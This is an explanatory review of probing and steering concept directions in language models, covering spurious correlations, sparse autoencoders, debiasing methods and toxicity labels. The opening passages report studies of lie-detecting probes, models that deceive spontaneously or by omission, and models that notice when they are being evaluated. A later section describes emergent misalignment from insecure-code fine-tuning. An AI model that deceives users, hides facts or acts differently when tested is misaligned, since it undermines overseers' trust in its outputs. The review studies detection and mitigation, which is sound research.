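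Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better, classifying 98% of the instructed examples correctly, whereas the best probe trained on instructed deception classified 89% of the spontaneous ones correctly. Training on instructed deception failed when the probe also had to classify the type of deception, as it recognised only 16% of the spontaneous inventions and 39% of the omissions. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger drop for other detectors, whose AUC was 0.94–0.98 overall but only 0.53–0.72 on lies the models had not been instructed to tell.

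Steering with the instructed directions usually had a larger effect than steering with the spontaneous ones. In the spontaneous scenarios, the judge rated invention at 6 out of 100 before steering, 85 after adding the instructed direction, and 46 after adding the spontaneous one. The exception was omission, which the spontaneous direction increased more. The instructed direction's usually larger effect may be because it contains the effect of an explicit command, so adding it works much like giving the command.

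Probes were most accurate on activations from the words of the response, but the most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. A probe for spontaneous deception at that token was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, so anyone who chose a steering direction by its accuracy as a detector would have rejected the one from that token.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes the opposite case. One direction distinguished invented names from real ones perfectly (AUC 1.000), but steering along it hardly changed whether the model made up facts about them. Another direction did make the model decline to answer, but it detected invented names only weakly.

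Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar split for tests. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that mention either a real user or an AI evaluator. In each of six models, its AUC for separating benchmark prompts from real user requests exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, though the two kinds of prompt again differed in format as well. The direction's score on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would write that it was being tested, with correlations below 0.19. At least 93.9% of the responses contained no such remark, which left little variation to predict. Yet steering towards the evaluator side made these remarks more common in the models they steered.

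## Separating correlated concepts: a controlled experiment and the available repairs

The prompts in the previous section differed in ways that no one had listed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From Isolation to Entanglement* by generating sentences from a grammar, so they knew four properties of every sentence and could set how strongly two of them were correlated.

### Four concepts with known labels

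The training set has 382,459 sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To create a correlation, Mueller and colleagues chose two values, such as positive sentiment and science, and made sentences with both values more frequent. For two balanced labels, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to κ = 0.75, and 0.9 to κ = 0.95. These labels are not balanced, so the conversion is only approximate.

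They ran the sentences through two small language models and compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of fixed directions, called features:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

The SAE usually has many more features than h has entries, but for any one input almost all the strengths f are zero. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing activations accurately with few active features. It uses no concept labels, so a person or another model has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

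To score both methods, Mueller and colleagues used the mean correlation coefficient:

1. For each value of a concept, find the feature whose strength correlates best with the true label. For a probe, use the probe's score.
2. Average these correlations over the values of each concept, then over the four concepts.

A score of 1 means that every concept has a feature or probe that follows it perfectly. The probes' scores stayed level until the correlation in the training data reached 0.5 and then fell, but they were higher than the SAEs' scores up to a correlation of 0.9. One SAE variant, trained on the differences between sentences in which some concepts change, kept roughly the same score up to a correlation of 1.0.

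The SAEs scored lower mainly because they spread each concept over several features. Most features tracked only one concept, but predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features.

### A probe can score well and still be tilted

The probes' results up to 0.5 need not contradict the proof by Kumar and colleagues that a probe will use correlated features even when it does not need them. The proof is about the probe's weights, and the mean correlation coefficient measures only the probe's output.

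Suppose a probe computes c + 0.3s, where c is the concept and s is a nuisance, and each is +1 or −1. In test data where the two are unrelated, the score has a correlation of 0.96 with c, and its sign is always right. The probe detects the concept well, but steering along its direction also moves the nuisance by 0.3 for every unit of the concept. Projecting the direction out would also mix the nuisance with the concept, as in the example with nurses and surgeons.

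Mueller and colleagues suggest that with a good method, one may not need to worry about a spurious correlation unless it is nearly complete. For detection, their data support this. For steering, Xenos and colleagues' topic-skewed examples, described in the first section, nearly halved a vector's score. (That vector was a difference in means, which takes in the full correlation even when a probe would not.)

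### Steering one concept moved the others

Mueller and colleagues then steered with the SAE feature that correlated best with each concept value, setting it to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes at the model's last layer measured how much each concept changed. A feature's selectivity is

(change in the intended concept value) / (sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts)

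with every change counted as positive. The table shows averages over the features.

| Type of SAE | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (fixed number of active features) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

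At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each is typically less than half the size of the intended effect, but that is still large for concepts as unrelated as tense and domain.

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in only two of the six comparisons. Most of the side effects therefore come from something other than the skewed training data, and balancing the data would not have removed them. The model's own directions may overlap, or the feature that best detects a concept may not be the one that controls it. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also push the model into an unnatural state. The probes that measured the side effects could also be slightly misaligned, so that a change in domain alone would register as a change in tense.

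When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). The side effects are therefore predictable, and a researcher who had measured them could try to cancel them with a second vector. But this requires knowing which concepts to measure, and the experiment had only four.

### Writing matched pairs

The most direct repair is to prevent the correlation by using matched pairs. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, describe a way of producing thousands of pairs with a language model, GPT-4o:

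1. Take 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books. These templates have nothing to do with any particular concept.
2. Write a definition of the concept, such as ambition. Ask one copy of GPT-4o to write a passage that shows the concept and another copy to write one that does not. Both imitate the structure of the same template.
3. Relabel every passage with a separate classifier, which is GPT-4o with a prompt containing the definition. Refine the prompt until the classifier is right on more than 90% of at least 360 passages that people have labelled.
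4. Keep only the pairs whose two passages received opposite labels.

This produced between 8,296 and 15,350 passages for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

In one pair for ambition, Jake confidently announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year," while Sarah posts with certainty, "I need the followers to see this." The sentences have a similar structure, but they also differ in the speaker's gender, whether they mention a number, and whether they set a deadline. Such differences average out over thousands of pairs if they are random. But if GPT-4o usually makes ambitious speakers men, gender becomes part of the direction. The relabelling step would not detect this, because it checks only whether ambition is present.

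The deadline is a harder case, since having goals for the future is arguably part of being ambitious. Whoever writes the definition of ambition decides whether it is, and the generator and the classifier both use that definition.

The filter in step 4 also favours clear cases. A passage with only a hint of ambition may get the same label as its partner, in which case the filter removes both. High accuracy on the remaining passages is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on borderline ones.

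Abdelwahab and colleagues tested their probes by randomising the labels or the activations, and by reducing the probes to fewer than 80 parameters. These controls show that a probe has not simply memorised its training data, but a probe that detects the speaker's gender instead of the intended concept could pass both. A classifier that only counts words is a useful additional check because it shows whether vocabulary alone is enough to predict the label.

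#### Pairs that bring in a new correlation

A language model that writes the pairs can also introduce an unintended correlation, such as the one between age and gender in the image generator example from the first section. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* describes two remedies. One is to ask the language model for balanced pairs, such as "a young person" and "an old person". The other is to average the activations over only the words that express the concept, here "young" and "old".

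In the sample images, the repaired direction ages a face without changing its gender. The comparison applies both remedies at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Averaging over selected words may not be enough by itself, because the activation at "old" can contain information about neighbouring words such as "man". Averaging also works only for concepts that particular words express, which rules out most cases of deception.

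### Balancing the data, and how far it can go

If the examples already exist, a researcher can add or remove some until the concept is no longer correlated with the nuisance. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this cannot remove every spurious correlation from a text dataset. They make the first part of their argument with four training examples:

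| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But a model can still memorise word pairs. If it learns that "very good" is always positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. To prevent this, the dataset would need to balance word pairs too, then groups of three, and so on.

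Balancing a dataset too much removes what the model should learn. Suppose the correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The two inputs together predict the output perfectly, but neither does alone. Balancing the pairs means adding each of the four combinations again with the opposite label, so the inputs no longer predict the label. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing in the text that predicts the label.

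Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all such correlations is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so. A model would not learn this from a dataset in which gifts are unwelcome as often as they are welcome. They accept that balancing reduces some spurious correlations and helps models generalise, but would rather give models more context, or let them abstain or ask when the context is insufficient.

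Their argument is weaker when the goal is to find a concept direction. To find a gender direction in biographies, a researcher only has to make gender independent of the nuisances that matter for her purpose, such as profession, rather than of every word. Biographies within each profession still contain plenty of information about gender. But she has to name the nuisances, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With ten two-valued nuisances, there are 1,024 combinations for each value of the concept, and many may have no examples, like the unaided "contradiction" answers in Yuan and Vlachos's study.

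Researchers can sometimes create the missing combinations, as Devbunova did for tests and ordinary requests. But balancing the labels may not prevent side effects, which Mueller and colleagues found even at a correlation of 0.1.

### Cleaning a steering vector afterwards

Several methods from autumn 2026 leave the examples unchanged and try to remove the nuisance from the vector. Each relies on another source of information instead of a list of nuisances.

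#### Comparing the spread of other concepts

Xenos and colleagues use examples of other concepts. If texts about many different concepts vary along some direction, such as topic, that direction probably does not belong to the target concept. For each concept, they compute a matrix S, the average of h hᵀ over its examples, with h measured from the mean of all the concepts' averages. S records how far the examples extend in every direction. They then form

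A = S(target) − r · (average S of the other concepts)

and keep the k directions with the largest eigenvalues of A. Along these directions, the target's examples extend far and those of the other concepts do not. The steering vector is the target's average, projected onto these directions.

Suppose each of the target's examples is a vector (1, s), where the first coordinate is the concept and the second is a nuisance that equals +1 in 90% of the examples and −1 in the rest. Their average is (1, 0.8). The other concepts' examples are (0, s), with s equally often +1 and −1. If we keep only one direction, r = 1 gives a vector proportional to (1, 0.55), and r = 10 gives one proportional to (1, 0.08), which contains almost no nuisance.

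Now suppose that s is always 0 in the other concepts' examples. These examples then provide no evidence that s is a nuisance, and the vector becomes proportional to (1, 1) for any value of r. This is worse than the average the method started from, because keeping the directions in which the target extends furthest also keeps the nuisance. The other concepts' examples therefore have to vary in the same unwanted ways as the target's.

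In the test with the topic-skewed examples, the method raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543, nearly as much as subtracting the known topic direction did, and lowered the vector's cosine with that direction to 0.07. It also outperformed every other steering method tested on four benchmarks and three language models. 23 human raters ranked five of the methods in the same order as the automatic judge. On AxBench, however, asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher (0.97 against 0.78 in Llama).

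Five to ten other concepts were enough for most of the improvement. The score peaked with 20 and was lower with 50, possibly because a larger collection is more likely to include concepts related to the target, and the method then suppresses the directions they share with it. The matrices also need enough examples per concept to be reliable.

#### Separating what contexts share

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, use labels for the context of each example, such as whether a harmful request is direct or disguised, perhaps as role-play. They point out that a direction from one context can fail in another either because it includes a nuisance or because the model represents the concept differently in the two contexts. Forcing a single direction on all contexts helps in the first case but discards part of the concept in the second.

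Their method, CARE, fits one direction w₀ for all contexts and a perpendicular correction w_z for each context z. The score for an example from context z is

w₀ · h + w_z · h + b

The method fits the weights jointly, with an optional penalty if w₀ predicts the concept better in some contexts than in others. If the user knows the context of a new example, she can use both parts. Otherwise, she can use only w₀.

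Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE by making the context predict the concept label during training and then weakening or reversing this association. CARE measured the concepts more accurately than ordinary probes and methods that search for a single stable direction, and it still worked for steering. The shared direction, w₀, also transferred to new contexts and datasets. However, a nuisance feature that accompanies the concept equally in every training context would also appear stable and be included in w₀. For example, if all the harmful requests were longer than the harmless ones, in both their direct and disguised forms, separating the forms would not remove length from w₀.

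#### Splitting a vector into named parts

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) start with two collections of text, such as answers to medical research questions and answers to everyday requests. They match each token's activation in the first collection with the most similar activation in the second, subtract one from the other, and train an SAE with only 16 features on the differences. They then steer a model with each feature, using one language model to describe what changed and others to judge which features are relevant, distinct and accurately described.

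For the medical texts, two to four of the 16 features remained. In one layer of Llama, they represented clinical treatment, references to research studies, frequent use of the word "patients", and immunology. The original difference in means mixed concepts like these. To measure this, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model on 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent change in each response, and compared the names. The average similarity between names was 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference in means and 0.33 to 0.46 for the remaining features.

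Narrower features should produce more consistent descriptions, but the filter could also have increased consistency, because it favoured features whose effects matched their descriptions. To check this, Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the same filter to random differences between activations. The filter explained part of the improvement, but the SAE's features were still more consistent in most cases.

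The method doesn't determine which parts belong to the concept. References to research studies could be part of what a researcher means by "medical", or they could just be common in this dataset, which consists of questions about research papers. The language models that judge relevance compare each feature with a description of the dataset, so they are likely to keep the feature for research references. A person who wants medical content without the academic style has to remove that feature herself.

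### Judging features instead of examples

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, make this kind of decision the main step of their method. They wanted to repair a classifier when the nuisance matches the task label on every training example. Reweighting can't help in that case because no example breaks the pattern.

They used the professional biographies from *Bias in Bios*, but trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses. It could learn gender, profession or both, and nothing in the labels favoured one over another. Their method, called SHIFT, works like this:

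1. For each SAE feature in the language model, estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if the feature were set to zero. Keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person look at each one, using passages from a general text collection that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely.
3. Set the features that she considers irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still at zero.

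Marks and colleagues found 67 features in step 1 and judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many involved language associated with women. The table shows the results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
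|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| With 55 features chosen using balanced gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier that had balanced labels from the start. Having people choose the features worked at least as well as choosing them automatically with labels that SHIFT never used. The extra information came from the people who inspected the features. They could see from other texts that a feature responded to "she", and they knew that this should not determine whether someone is a nurse.

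#### Would deleting the words have been enough?

The later post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that this test cannot establish that SAEs are necessary, because it is too easy. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and training a new classifier on an early layer gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining. At the deeper layer that Marks and colleagues used, the same deletion gave only 86.5%.

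The features were also mostly about single words. Ten of the 55 came from the model's embedding layer, which represents each word before the model has used any context. Setting only those ten to zero gave 85.6% accuracy, and 72.3% in the worst group. Setting only the other 45 to zero gave 84% and 58.5%.

SHIFT removed the classifier's reliance on gender, so the criticism concerns its advantage over simpler methods. Word deletion is not a general solution. When De-Arteaga and colleagues tried it on all 28 occupations, the gaps in recognition rates still followed the share of women in each occupation. Nurses and professors, however, are easy to tell apart by their remaining words. A better test would use a nuisance that no list of words can capture. The post suggests separating sycophancy from correctness in the models that score a chatbot's answers during training.

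Deleting words and judging features both depend on someone's idea of what is relevant. Pronouns are an easy case, but a feature that responds to women's health is harder because, like the word "women" in a physician's biography, it can be evidence of both profession and gender.

The results of Mueller and colleagues add two technical problems. If a concept is spread over about ten features, the person has to find all of them, and editing a feature that seems to follow only one concept may still change others. SAEs also miss part of the activation. In the models Marks and colleagues used, the error term, which nobody can inspect, contained 1% to 15% of the variance.

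#### Removing a concept while the model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses human judgement in the same way but acts earlier. People examine directions in the model's activations and pick out those that represent something the model should not learn from its new training data. The researchers then remove these directions during training, so the model cannot reduce its errors by relying on them.

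One use is against emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained to write insecure code can also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Every training example combines insecure code with an apparent intention to deceive the user, and the model learns both. When the same kind of code has an educational purpose, the harmful answers to unrelated questions do not appear.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to concept ablation fine-tuning. First, someone has to recognise the unwanted concept in advance, but emergent misalignment came as a surprise. Second, removing a direction also removes its legitimate uses. For example, a coding model may need a representation of malicious intent to recognise an attack.

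Their alternative, GRASP, lets the model keep the concept but stops training from increasing its reliance on it. They first train the model in the ordinary way and calculate how its weight matrices changed. The largest component of each change has the form uvᵀ, where v is the direction the layer reads from and u is the direction it writes to. They then discard the trained weights and start again, subtracting this component from every gradient g:

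g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misaligned answers to about a fifth. In a third test, training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users had shifted a model's political answers to the right, and GRASP more than halved the shift.

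GRASP assumes that the unwanted concept is the largest and most uniform part of what the model learns, while the task consists of many smaller parts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this is likely when the model assigns the concept a low probability, as it would for malicious intent in ordinary code. If the assumption fails, their guarantee no longer applies, which they consider an advantage because no false guarantee is given. But the algorithm still removes the largest component, which could be the task itself if the task is simple and there is no strong unwanted concept. They recommend inspecting the directions and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove them. For the financial advice, that means deciding which parts of an answer are political and which are just advice about money.

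## Toxicity: whose labels define the concept

Nearly everyone who inspects the features of a biography classifier will agree that "she" is no evidence of being a nurse, but people agree much less about which online comments are toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed how people rate such comments and found some disagreement on 85% of them. A concept direction for toxicity therefore depends on whose ratings researchers use and how they combine them.

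### From a comment to a changed model

Much of the labelled toxicity data comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses 127,820 comments from Wikipedia pages where editors discuss articles. It defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a discussion". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the larger Civil Comments dataset, which has 1.8 million comments from online forums. Its definition is almost the same, but refers to what would make "someone" want to leave. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

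According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, between 3 and 10 people rated a typical comment. If 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a model trained on the data might predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic. A researcher who needs a yes-or-no label has to choose a cut-off, and the obvious choice is half of the raters.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, went all the way from such labels to a changed model, the small language model GPT-2:

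1. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 Jigsaw comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, using activations from the last layer averaged over all tokens.
2. They searched GPT-2's weights for vectors that point in a similar direction to the probe's. At each layer, the model adds thousands of fixed vectors to its activation, in amounts that depend on the text.
3. They subtracted a toxicity vector from the last layer's activation while the model continued 1,199 prompts known to elicit very toxic text.

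The table shows the results. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Vector subtracted | Toxicity score | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| The probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| One of the most toxic vectors in the weights | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Main component of 128 toxic vectors | 0.268 | 23.5 |

The label "toxic" seems to have combined several kinds of language, judging by the words that each vector makes more likely. One vector promotes swearwords, another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promotes sexual terms. One component of the 128 vectors promotes "girlfriends" and words for women's bodies. Lee and colleagues call it particularly gendered and attribute this to the dataset and the language model. Somebody who wants a chatbot to stop insulting people may not object to the word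 "girlfriends".

The evaluation could not have revealed a problem with the labels. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, Jigsaw's own classifier, which also learned from crowdworkers' ratings. If raters often mark a harmless dialect as toxic, the probe learns to detect the dialect, subtracting the probe's direction suppresses it, and Perspective may well score the output as less toxic. Perplexity on Wikipedia text would hardly change, because encyclopedia articles contain little dialect. The probe's 94% accuracy on new comments only measures agreement with the same labels, and if about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in Dixon and colleagues' test set, always answering "non-toxic" would be right about 90% of the time.

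Lee and colleagues also trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely. They produced the toxic half of each pair by pushing GPT-2 towards the probe's direction, so what counted as toxic also depended on the probe. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors in the weights were practically unchanged. Training had only made the model activate them less. When they multiplied by ten the weights that trigger seven of these vectors, the score rose again to 0.458.

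### Three reasons for disagreement

The definition of toxicity changes depending on whether raters are asked if a comment would make them leave or if it would make someone leave. Two raters can give opposite answers to the first question and both be right. The answer to the second is yes if even one person would leave, however many would stay. A majority label records whether most of these particular raters called the comment toxic, which doesn't settle either question.

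In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers whether a tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, crowdworkers answered "yes" to the first question 26.9% of the time and to the second 42.5% of the time.

Even with a fixed question, raters can disagree for different reasons:

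- A rater can make a mistake. She may misread the comment, or not know that a phrase is friendly in the writer's dialect. She would change her answer if someone pointed this out.
- The boundary can be vague. Rudeness comes in degrees, and the definition doesn't say how much is too much. A rater might answer differently next week, and she wouldn't accuse a colleague who drew the line elsewhere of an error.
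- The dispute can be genuine. Two raters understand the comment and agree on the facts, but one thinks that swearing is worse than polite prejudice and the other thinks the opposite.

Random labelling mistakes mostly shorten a difference-in-means concept vector, as Anderson and colleagues found for other behaviours. Uncertainty about borderline comments should have much the same effect if it affects all kinds of comment equally. But a mistake that most raters share, or a dispute decided by majority, changes the labels of a particular kind of comment and so rotates the vector.

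### A hundred comments

Suppose everyone agrees that 30 of the 100 comments in a dataset are insults. Another 20 are harmless remarks in a dialect, and the other 50 are neither. We can describe each comment by two numbers, (insult, dialect), where 1 means present and 0 means absent.

If the majority marks the dialect remarks as toxic, there are 50 toxic comments. Of these, 60% are insults and 40% are dialect remarks, so their average is (0.6, 0.4). The average of the non-toxic comments is (0, 0). The difference in means is

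v = (0.6, 0.4)

If the majority marks the dialect remarks as non-toxic, the toxic comments average (1, 0). The non-toxic ones now include 20 dialect remarks out of 70, so they average (0, 0.29), and

v = (1, −0.29)

The two directions are 50 degrees apart, although the comments and the judgments about insults are the same. With the first set of labels, subtracting enough of the direction to take a comment's insult value from 1 to 0 also lowers its dialect value by 0.67. With the second set, it raises the dialect value by 0.29, so the model would write somewhat more dialect than before.

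The second direction is tilted because none of the insults is in dialect. Adding 12 insults in dialect would give both groups the same share of dialect (12 out of 42 and 20 out of 70) and make the direction exactly (1, 0). But which correlation is spurious depends on the definition of toxicity, and this fix assumes that the dialect remarks are harmless. Someone who considers the dialect itself disrespectful would say that the first direction is correct and that balancing removes part of the concept.

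Automatic methods still involve this decision. For instance, the method of Xenos and colleagues will tend to remove dialect from the toxicity direction if the examples of other concepts vary in dialect, regardless of what the raters meant by "toxic".

### Words for identities

Almost everyone would agree that some correlations a toxicity classifier learns are mistakes. Early versions of Dixon and colleagues' classifier gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, roughly 58% of the comments with "gay" were toxic. Most of those labels could have been correct, because people often use the word to attack others. The classifier erred because the dataset contained too few ordinary uses of it.

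Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 Wikipedia passages that contained such identity terms and assumed that they were non-toxic. They checked 1,000 of them and confirmed this for 99.5%. They balanced the data separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. To measure the effect, they inserted about 50 identity terms into simple sentences and added up the differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The sum fell from 74.1 to 52.9, whereas adding random Wikipedia passages raised it to 77.7. The classifier performed about as well as before on ordinary comments.

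Borkan and colleagues later asked people which identities each comment referred to, which also catches phrases such as "same-sex marriage". In their data, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that referred to gay or lesbian people and 15% of those that referred to men. They found that a later version of Perspective, trained on rebalanced data, was less biased than the first on short comments, where the developers had added most of the new examples, but the difference was much smaller across comments of all lengths.

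### Dialect

Toxicity labels are themselves in doubt when the text is in dialect. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless.

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train abuse detectors. A program estimated from the words in each tweet how likely it was to be in African American English. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.36 with "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often the classifiers applied these labels to tweets when the raters had not.

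| Label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The raters' labels count as correct in the table, so these errors are in addition to any the raters made. The raters judged these tweets inoffensive, but the classifier labeled them offensive. So even someone who accepts every label in the collection should regard this part of the correlation as spurious.

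The problem extends beyond these two collections. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. Removing information about the author's race from the activations, as in the earlier experiments on tweet sentiment, would only partly fix this, because many people who write in the dialect's style are not Black and many Black authors write in other styles.

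To find out how many of the labels were mistakes, Sap and colleagues showed one group of raters each tweet's estimated dialect and had another group consider the author's likely race. A control group saw only the text. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| Information given | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
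| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Roughly a quarter of the "yes" answers about other people therefore depended on not knowing, or not thinking about, the dialect. These answers fit the description of a mistake, although Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Of the tweets that still got a "yes", some are probably offensive by any standard, and others may be vague or disputed cases.

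More information can make raters stricter as well as more lenient. In *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of comments to be toxic when they could see the context. A remark that looks harmless by itself may turn out to be cruel when raters can see the comment it replies to.

### What detoxification did to dialect

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined the effects of using such labels, in this case from Civil Comments, to detoxify GPT-2. They tested four methods. The closest to steering, PPLM, trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations and, while the model writes, repeatedly moves the activations in the direction that lowers the toxicity score. The other three fine-tune the model on non-toxic text, combine it with a second model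 trained on such text (GeDi), or generate ten continuations and keep the least toxic.

All four made the output less toxic. PPLM also multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

To test the effect on dialect, Xu and colleagues used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in white-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. As they strengthened detoxification with GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. Human judges also found that, compared with unmodified GPT-2, all the detoxified models had more trouble staying on topic after a prompt in African American English than after one in white-aligned English.

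Xu and colleagues blame two biases in the training data. Raters mislabel African American English as toxic (annotation bias), and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for minorities become associated with toxicity (sampling bias). Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a third. The training data were forum comments and the test data were tweets. Tweets in African American English may differ more from the forum comments than other tweets do, in which case any strong intervention could damage the dialect more. Repeating the experiment with corrected labels would show how much of the damage comes from the raters.

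Xu and colleagues had removed disputed comments, which they defined as those that between 10% and 50% of raters called toxic, but this did not prevent the damage. The filter kept comments that just over half of raters called toxic, and these counted as fully toxic. In the example with 100 comments, the direction computed after filtering would be the ideal (1, 0) if 45% of raters called the dialect remarks toxic, but (0.6, 0.4) if 55% did.

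### Raters' attitudes

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found a pattern of disagreement between raters that differences in strictness can't explain, so adjusting each person's threshold would not correct for it. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as one that asks why there is no white history month. Five contained swearwords but no hostility, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. The other five were harmless posts in African American English. The table shows how the raters' attitudes correlated with their ratings of offensiveness.

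| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearwords |
|---|---|---|
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Belief that there is a correct way to use English | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |

Traditionalist raters were more lenient than others about the anti-Black posts but stricter about the swearing. Raising or lowering their threshold would bring them closer to the other raters on one kind of post and further away on the other. The two groups rank the posts differently, as we would expect if people disagree about what makes a post toxic.

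Ratings of the anti-Black posts correlated most strongly with a scale of racist beliefs (−0.51), which includes denying that racial inequality exists. Whether inequality exists is a question of fact, so for some raters the disagreement may come from a factual mistake. But the scale also measures resentment, and the ratings also correlated with how much people value free speech (−0.39) and how harmful they think hate speech is (+0.45). Those attitudes depend partly on values, so presenting the facts would probably not remove the disagreement.

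The evidence on dialect is weaker. Among the 641 raters, no attitude was significantly related to how offensive they found the posts in African American English. In a second study of 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative and traditionalist raters found such posts somewhat more offensive. Many of these posts contained swearwords or slurs, so some raters may have been reacting to those rather than to the dialect.

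Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts also correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of raters who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of raters who scored low (0.17). The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues describe the comparison as a pilot study. It is weak evidence that a classifier can reproduce one group's view of toxicity without anyone having chosen that group.

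### Is toxicity an essentially contested concept?

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that disputes about the proper use of words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice" never end, but are still reasonable because each side has good arguments. He gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind, and toxicity meets some of them better than others.

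| Gallie's condition | Toxicity |
|---|---|
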